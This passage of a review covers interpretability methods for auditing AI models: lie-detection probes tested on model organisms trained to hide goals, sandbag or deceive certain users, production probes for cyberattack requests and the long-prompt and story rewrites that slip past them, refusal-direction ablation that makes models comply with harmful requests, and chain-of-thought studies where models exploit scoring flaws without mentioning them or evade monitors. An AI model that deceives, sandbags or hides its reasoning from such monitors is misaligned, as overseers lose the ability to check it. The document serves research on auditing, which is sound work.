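Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.75 means both probes still tended to score lies above honest answers. But at the thresholds the researchers had set on ordinary text, the older probe was nearly useless. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, although they might contribute to a broader audit.

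Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, replied with more data and larger probes. They built a set of 163,016 transcripts in which the context shows whether a statement is false. For example, if a tool's output shows that a test failed and the model writes that it passed, nobody has to guess what the model believed. They tested the probes on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, after instructing some of them to pursue a hidden side task as well as the user's task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one benchmark and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest language models that read only the agents' actions.

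They also tested probes on eight organisms that denied a hidden goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of them, 81% and 83% for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately did badly at maths. This is a large improvement, but the probes may account for less of it than it seems. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This simple method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

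Another weakness was that the probe's results for one organism depended on the type of user. The researchers had trained this model to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials made to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona in some sense does not believe it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model as a free user would have learned almost nothing from the probe about how the model treats businesses.

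A failed probe is also easy to misread. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied probes trained to recognise the truth only on cases where the model complied with a request to answer honestly. On deceptive cases their AUROC was close to zero, meaning that they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. They could not do this without information that separates true from false, so the low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on honest cases can learn either one. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive cases reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer.

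### Probes on production models

Developers already use probes to detect harmful requests. Labels are easier to obtain for this task because experts can judge a request without knowing what the model believes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no very long prompts. The table compares a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, the probe they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

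| Test prompts | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks, share missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts, share missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, share missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories, share missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary coding requests, false alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
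| Harmless security questions, false alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

Averaging can fail on long prompts. Suppose each of 50 tokens in an attack scores +9 and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is +4, a clear alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe avoids this by computing a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeping the highest one. But taking a maximum over a long prompt gives a probe more chances to raise a false alarm. One design that used maxima missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

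These results show that a probe can be useful in production even if it is unreliable on some kinds of input. Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in Gemini, though Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a probe catches 99% of real cases, gives false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, and monitors a million conversations of which one in 10,000 is harmful. There are 100 harmful conversations, and the probe catches 99 of them. There are also 999,900 harmless conversations, and it flags 9,999 of those. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. In general, if r is the share of cases that are real, t the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

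r t / (r t + (1 − r) f)

For half the alarms to be correct when r is one in 10,000, the false-positive rate would also have to fall to about one in 10,000. AUROC and balanced accuracy don't reflect this requirement because they don't depend on how common real cases are.

Lowering the false-positive rate usually lowers recall. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents under pressure, reports a probe for false statements with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when false alarms were allowed on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they were allowed on 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in the text and could not have detected anything that existed only inside Gemini.

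Long tasks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a probe with a 1% false-positive rate checks an agent after each of 50 steps, and the errors are independent, 39% of honest runs will trigger at least one alarm. Errors within a run tend to occur together, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Developers deal with the problem by using the probe as a first filter. In the example of a million conversations, adding a second check that was equally accurate and made independent errors would leave 98 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested such a system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it block anything. A linear probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute, and the two together flagged 0.05%. The second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. On earlier test data, the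 scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

### Ablation, patching and steering on one sentence

Everything so far concerns information that a probe can read. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene on it. A standard example is indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to continue this sentence:

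"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, usually predicts "Mary". Researchers measure this preference by subtracting the score (the logit) it gives "John" from the score it gives "Mary". Suppose this logit difference is 3.

**Ablation** removes part of a model's computation and measures the effect. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each of which computes attention separately and adds its result to the residual stream. A researcher replaces one head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and runs the rest of the network. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the prediction depended on that head, but the researcher can't tell from this result what information the head supplied.

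Ablation can also target a single direction, such as the one that a probe has learned. If w is the probe's direction, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

which removes everything that lies along w and leaves the rest. A model may represent a property along several directions, though. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly trained a deception probe, removed its direction and trained another. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model. Removing one of them and seeing no change would say little about whether the model uses the property.

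**Activation patching** swaps in an activation from another input, which makes it possible to test a specific piece of information. It needs a second prompt that differs only in that respect:

"When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The correct answer is now "John". Suppose that the logit difference, still calculated as "Mary" minus "John", is −3. The researcher then takes these steps:

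1. Run the second prompt and save the output of one attention head at the last word.
2. Run the first prompt again, but put the saved output in place of that head's own.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and measure the logit difference.

If the result is 1, the patch has moved the prediction by 2 out of a possible 6, or one third of the way. Both prompts start with the same two names in the same order, so the head must have supplied information about which name appears again.

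Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads by patching and ablating many heads and the connections between them. In simplified form, some heads respond to the second "John" by attending to the first, which marks the name as a repeat. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence and reduce the attention that a final group, the name mover heads, gives to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements a given algorithm, formalizes this kind of reasoning.

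**Steering** adds a direction without taking an activation from a particular second input. A common way to find the direction is to subtract the average activation in one condition from the average in another:

v = average of h in condition A − average of h in condition B

h̃ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Here, condition A could be prompts that repeat the name that came first, and condition B prompts that repeat the name that came second. Adding v at the last word of our first sentence should then move the prediction from "Mary" towards "John". Steering also works on broader behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found a direction that controlled refusals in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Anthropic used steering in its audit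 of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When an intervention misleads

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant because other parts compensate. Wang and colleagues found that removing the name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only about 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name instead. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in a larger model and named it the Hydra effect. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

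Researchers can avoid much of this problem by measuring a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the final scores while everything after it stays fixed. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference but removing it lowers the total by only 0.2, later parts have compensated for the other 1.8. Researchers can also remove a head and its suspected backups together. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair is usually incomplete and varies from prompt to prompt. Self-repair therefore casts more doubt on the conclusion that a part does nothing than on the conclusion that it does something.

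An intervention can also create activations unlike any that the model normally produces. If a head's output is never close to zero, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers for reasons that have nothing to do with names. Replacing the output with an average is less disruptive, but the average of many real activations may not resemble any of them. Patching in an activation from a real prompt avoids this problem, at least for the part being swapped. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding random noise to the input with replacing words by similar ones. They found that the two methods could identify different parts of the model as important, and recommended replacing words because noise is more likely to push the model outside its normal range.

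Even then, a patched network contains a mixture of activations that no single sentence would produce. Some represent John as the repeated name, while others represent Mary. Any experiment has to create a situation that would not otherwise have occurred, but the experimenter still has to show that the effect comes from the information and not from the unusual mixture. A result is more convincing if it holds for several kinds of replacement and if the activations downstream stay within their usual range.

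The hardest problem concerns patching along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as predicted even though the model does not normally use that direction. A network with three hidden units is enough to show how. For an input x, let the hidden units be

h = (x, 0, x)

and let the output be y = 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x, and all of the information travels through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

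Suppose we now patch from x = 5 into x = 1, but only along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve the third unit. The hidden vectors are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so they differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch produces this output by using the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally silent. The matching output therefore makes it look as if the network stores x along v when it does not.

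We can detect the illusion with a wider patch. If we swap the first two units completely, the hidden vector becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output is still 1. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Patching along one direction in an MLP layer clearly affected the prediction, but patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al.* They showed that the definition also counts some intuitively acceptable explanations as illusions, so it can reject good explanations. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss a direction merely because part of it has no effect on the output. It does not justify using v to explain the three-unit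 example, where we know that the network never uses that direction. v works for controlling the output, but it is wrong as an account of how the network normally computes its answer.

### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe does well on new examples and has high selectivity | The activations at that layer contain information that predicts the label on inputs of this kind | Whether the information is the concept or something correlated with it, and whether the model uses it |
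| A probe fails | This type of probe could not read the property after this training | Whether the information is there in another form |
| Ablation changes the output | On these inputs, the output depends on what the researcher removed | What information it carried, and whether the replacement caused damage of its own |
| Ablation changes nothing | The model can produce this output without that part | Whether the model normally uses it |
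| Patching moves the output towards the other prompt's answer | The swapped activation carries a difference that can change the answer | Whether the model normally uses that route, especially if the patch covers a single direction |
| Steering changes behaviour as predicted | Adding to the direction can cause the behaviour | Whether the direction causes the behaviour in ordinary use, and what else it changes |

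How much of this evidence someone needs depends on their purpose. A monitor only has to detect trouble, so readable information may be enough. Barez and colleagues describe probes for "sleeper agents", which are models researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A probe's direction was the difference between average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99%, although nobody had shown that the models used that direction.

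But knowing whether the model uses the information would help predict how long such a monitor will keep working. If a model misbehaves without using the information a probe reads, further training could remove that information and leave the misbehaviour unchanged. If the misbehaviour depends on the information, the information is harder to remove, although the model could still come to represent it in a form the probe cannot read.

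## Feature and circuit descriptions and their faithfulness to the model

A probe can only test for a concept that a researcher has already chosen. Auditors also want to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, and to see how a model combines them. The most common method is to train a second network to imitate part of the model in a more readable form, and then describe that network. The description holds for the original model only as far as the imitation is accurate.

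### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h, often from the residual stream, and rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and φ is a simple function such as ReLU. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. f has many entries because the model has more features than dimensions if the superposition hypothesis is right. For example, one autoencoder for GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 24,576, of which about 74 are active at a time.

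The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the description leaves out. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the sizes of the entries of f, and it penalises long descriptions. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Nothing in the loss rewards features that people can understand or that the model uses, but researchers hope that sparsity will produce features with both properties.

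The earlier example of three colours stored in two dimensions shows how a description can be right about the features and still lose information. Suppose an autoencoder uses the three colour arrows for both encoding and decoding, with no constants. It rebuilds pure red exactly. For red and green together, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87), the feature values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rebuilt vector is (0.25, 0.43). The active features match the right colours, but the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original.

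The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, training minimises (1 − a)² + λa, where a is the strength the autoencoder gives. The minimum is at a = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9. Some newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

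In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic's researchers boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the model brought the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant.

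New features are identified only by number, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model is given passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. To score the description, a model uses it to predict which other passages will activate the feature. These labels can oversimplify what a feature responds to. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. A labeller given only the strongest activations can easily miss these other responses.

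Features can also be faulty. Barez and colleagues list several known problems, including dead features, which never activate, and duplicates. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some cases from a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" because another feature already covers that word. An auditor relying on the general feature would see an unexplained gap.

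### From transcoders to attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same structure and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output:

TC(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

The transcoder can then replace the MLP. Each of its features adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, and features in later layers read from the stream along fixed directions, so researchers can calculate how strongly one feature contributes to another.

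Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this property in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to draw attribution graphs, which show how features combine to produce a model's output on one prompt. Their transcoders were cross-layer, meaning that a feature could contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers as well as its own. They built a graph in five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns.
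2. Replace the MLPs with transcoders, and hold attention at the saved patterns.
3. Wherever the transcoders fail to match the original, add the missing part back as an "error node".
4. For each pair of connected features, calculate how much the earlier one contributes to the input of the later one.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter little to the output, and group features with similar meanings.

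The contribution in step 4 is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of the earlier feature s and w(s → t) is the strength of its connection to the later feature t. Suppose that a feature for planning to say "rabbit" receives a total input of 5. A feature for words that rhyme with "grab it" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.75, so it contributes 3. A feature for carrots has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5, so it contributes 1. The last 1 comes from an error node. A fifth of the input is then unexplained, and the graph at least makes this visible.

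The numbers are invented, but the rhyming example comes from a real experiment. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As TIME recounts, Anthropic's researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They found that it was already representing possible rhymes at the break between the lines. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". This intervention is better evidence than the graph alone because it changed the original model and had an effect we would expect from the graph.

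Error nodes make the patched replacement model produce the same output as the original on the prompt being studied, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. Without error nodes, the largest replacement Anthropic tested on an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Graphs also hold attention fixed, so they cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which may be the most important part of a computation.

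In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successful examples captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The published examples show what the method can do when it works. An auditor cannot limit herself to prompts where it works, because the behaviour she needs to explain may occur on one where it doesn't.

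### Comparisons with simpler methods and random networks

If the features in an autoencoder are close to the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Autoencoders trained on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

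The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, ĥ, and it too did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on h. Both probes could use every entry of their input vectors, so the difference suggests that some of the information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction error.

The comparison favours probes in that the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. Autoencoders are meant to be most useful when researchers have neither advantage, and the DeepMind team did find them helpful for spotting misleading patterns in datasets. But an open-ended search also misses any information in the reconstruction error. The team made autoencoder research a lower priority after these results. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, cites a similar finding on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, where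 sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines.

Researchers can also test whether the labels depend on anything the model has learned. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite an experiment in which autoencoders trained on randomly initialised models received automatic labelling scores similar to those for trained models. The experiment resembles the 2018 sanity checks on saliency maps.

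A random network can produce features with good labels because its activations still depend on the text. If every occurrence of "Tuesday" produces a similar vector, an autoencoder can learn a feature for that vector, and a labeller will describe the feature correctly. The label is true of the text, but it doesn't show that the network computes anything interesting. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but an average labelling score cannot distinguish them from the rest. Researchers who report such a score should also report the score that the same procedure gives on a random network.

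Two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features, so it is unclear whether a model has a single correct description.

### Whether the features survive a paraphrase

A reconstruction that is good on average may still fail on unusual inputs, and people who want to get past an auditor will look for those inputs. Ladner and Althoff examined this problem in September 2026, reasoning that if two sentences mean the same thing, a faithful description of a robust model should list mostly the same features for both. Otherwise, an auditor who screens requests by their most active features could allow one wording of a request and reject another.

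They measured the overlap between two lists of features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose that the four most active features are A, B, C and D for the original sentence and A, B, E and F for the paraphrase. The lists share two features out of six, so the index is 2/6, or 0.33. For two lists of 20 that share s features, it is

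J = s / (40 − s)

Sharing ten features therefore gives 0.33 and not 0.5, and sharing two gives 0.05.

The tests covered five families of open models, using sparse autoencoders for all five and transcoders for four. The changes ranged from replacing one word with a synonym to rewriting the sentence. The table gives the overlap of the 20 most active features.

| Model | Replacement | One word changed, average over layers | Sentence rewritten, average over layers | Sentence rewritten, worst layer |
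|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
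| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The paper emphasises drops of 73% and 95% from perfect overlap, but both come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, the most fragile replacement in the table. On average, the Gemma 2 autoencoder kept the equivalent of 17 or 18 of its 20 features when one word was changed, and about 14 when the sentence was rewritten.

These results also describe the worst case a search could find, not typical paraphrases. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations of several paraphrases and noted the smallest and largest value of every entry. They then searched the box of all activations within those limits for the point with the least overlap. The box may contain combinations of values that no actual sentence produces, so the figures could overstate how much a real paraphrase disturbs the features. But the search may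 also have missed points in the box with even less overlap.

### A certified bound on the reconstruction error

High overlap alone would not show that a replacement is faithful. A replacement that activated the same 20 features for every input would score a perfect 1 but be useless to an auditor. Ladner and Althoff therefore also limit the error in the replacement's output. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the model if, for every activation in the box, each entry of its output differs from the correct value by at most δ. The correct output is h for an autoencoder and MLP(h) for a transcoder. If the only error vector were (0.2, −0.7, 0.1), δ would have to be at least 0.7.

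A search can find large errors but cannot prove that there are no larger ones. The researchers therefore used a verifier, a program that calculates a region certain to contain every possible output. Suppose that h is a single number between 1 and 3, that the MLP computes 2h, and that the transcoder computes 3h − 2. The difference is 2 − h, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the smallest valid δ is 1. A crude verifier might calculate the two ranges separately, as 2 to 6 and 1 to 7, and so place the difference between −5 and 5, which gives a correct but loose bound of 5. Ladner and Althoff reduced this looseness by tracking the two networks together, though some remains.

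At layer 1 of GPT-2, they certified that the autoencoder's error was typically below 1. Altering the input had changed the model's own residual stream by about that much. The bounds became much looser in later layers. The errors found by search also grew, so a weak verifier cannot fully explain the looser bounds. Each proof covers a single layer, and chaining the proofs to cover a whole model would need larger boxes, about five times larger for the layer 6 autoencoder.

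The researchers trained the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6 further, using a loss that also penalised the size of the region of possible errors. This made the certified bound roughly 90% tighter and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. But the bound had been very loose before retraining, and its median afterwards was still about 50. For a quarter of the test sentences, it exceeded 870. When the box extended only 0.01 in each direction from the original input, retraining loosened the bound, raising its median from 11 to 30.

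The same calculations show which features are certain to stay among the most active. Suppose that we keep the top two of four features, and that anywhere in the box their values must lie in these ranges:

| Feature | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

A and B are the top two for the original sentence. Only B could overtake A, so A is certain to stay in the top two. Both A and C could exceed B's lowest value of 3, so B might drop out. So we can guarantee one of the two features. For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only 2 to 3 of the top 20, even after retraining. The other 17 or 18 may also stay, but nobody has proved that they do.

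Ladner and Althoff point out that GPT-2 is fragile. Its next-token prediction changed on 21% of the paraphrases that altered a single word. They attribute the small number of guaranteed features after retraining largely to this fragility. A faithful description should change when the model's computation does, so some of the lost overlap may accurately reflect the model. A more informative test would compare only paraphrases that hardly changed the model's later activations and output, since a large change in the features would then be hard to attribute to the model.

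They also note that a faithful replacement can be incomplete. If it has too few features, it may have none for the dangerous concept an auditor is looking for. The fall from 74 active features to 14 makes the description easier to read, but the shorter description may merge or omit distinctions that matter.

### Models trained to have readable circuits

The difficulties above come from training a model first and trying to make it readable afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers to be readable from the start. They forced almost all the weights to be zero, in the most extreme case all but about one in a thousand. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

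They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task they removed as many parts of the model as possible, replacing their activations with averages, while keeping performance above a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that were equally good at predicting text.

The circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe in full. One neuron activates on any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. These are all parts of the model itself, so the description involves no replacement model and no reconstruction error.

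Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the method does not make existing models readable. The researchers tried connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one, but the sparse model then serves as a replacement for the ordinary one, and its faithfulness is again uncertain. Even within a sparse model, a small circuit can perform a task without accounting for everything the full model does on it. Gao has admitted that every method still scores zero on the strictest metrics for explanations of this kind.

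### The case that most neurons are already legible

Replacement models would be less necessary if the original model's neurons were readable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that most of them are. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attracted attention partly because he had helped establish the opposite view. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper has not yet been published.

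Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cats and cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors presented it as a neuron that mixed unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, but not to a snail's shell, and round shapes inhibit it. These cases support his new explanation because a neuron that simply combined cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a pool table. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

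Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire several meanings through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related meanings as it learns, whereas superposition would put unrelated features together. One language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In extracts quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata also describes a neuron that responded to "pr" and to apparently meaningless encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they also contained "pr" words.

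He supports the examples with estimates of how many neurons have one main meaning:

| Model | When | What Cammarata estimated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023, at OpenAI | He could interpret 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | About 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026, preliminary | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood |

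(A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active.)

The figures for GPT-2 XL come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement, as thezvi warns, because the models and standards differ. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL reflect different tools and criteria. The result depends much more on what counts as one meaning than on sampling error, which with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way.

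Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought that Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, IBTimes UK reports. Several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. If a description can be as broad as Elhage and colleagues' "cat plus car", almost any neuron has one meaning.

As a control, researchers could mix real neurons with artificial ones, each the sum of two unrelated neurons, and have the same auditors label them all without knowing which were which. If the auditors also found one main meaning for most of the artificial neurons, the 90% result would be weak evidence about the model. Researchers could also repeat the audit on a random network, as they have already done with autoencoders.

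Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that a harmless-looking neuron could do something dangerous in combination with others, even if every label is right. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons make about 47 billion pairs, and a list of single meanings doesn't explain what any of those pairs does. Cammarata answers that each neuron researchers explain narrows the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword, so mapping the whole network could be easier than finding a single concept such as deception. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

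Other critics doubt that the essay advances the field much. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone may know what activates a neuron without knowing how earlier layers computed its input or what later layers do with its output. A safety auditor needs to know all three.

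## Reasoning traces and activations translated into words

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a computation as numbered features, which someone still has to label. An explanation in ordinary language would be easier to use, and language models can write one for almost anything. Such an explanation is a kind of testimony and can be fluent but wrong, so an assessor needs to know what would make it true and whether its source had access to the facts. The source may be the model itself, explaining its reasoning as it works, or a separate tool that translates the model's activations into words.

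### Planted hints

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehaviour. A chain of thought is faithful if it includes every consideration that influenced the answer and no others. Nobody can check this directly in ordinary use, so researchers set up cases in which they already know one of the causes of the answer.

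Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a line of metadata that lists C as correct. If the model now answers C, and rarely does so without the hint, the hint very probably caused the change. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings their chains of thought mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. Developers have since replaced both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, so these percentages are weak evidence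 about current models.

The test can only detect whether a chain of thought omits the hint. A chain of thought that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the rest of the model's reasoning, and an omission doesn't show that the model was trying to conceal anything.

### Reasoning that a model needs to write down

If a hint gives the answer, a model can use it while computing a single token and doesn't need to write about it. A long problem can take more steps than a transformer can carry out before producing a token, because it has a fixed number of layers. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there, so the written reasoning becomes part of the computation. On an easy problem, the reasoning may only accompany an answer that the model could have reached without it.

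Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They replaced simple hints with hints that took several steps to use, and the models then wrote those steps in their chains of thought. The low scores on simple hints are therefore weak evidence about a model planning something complicated.

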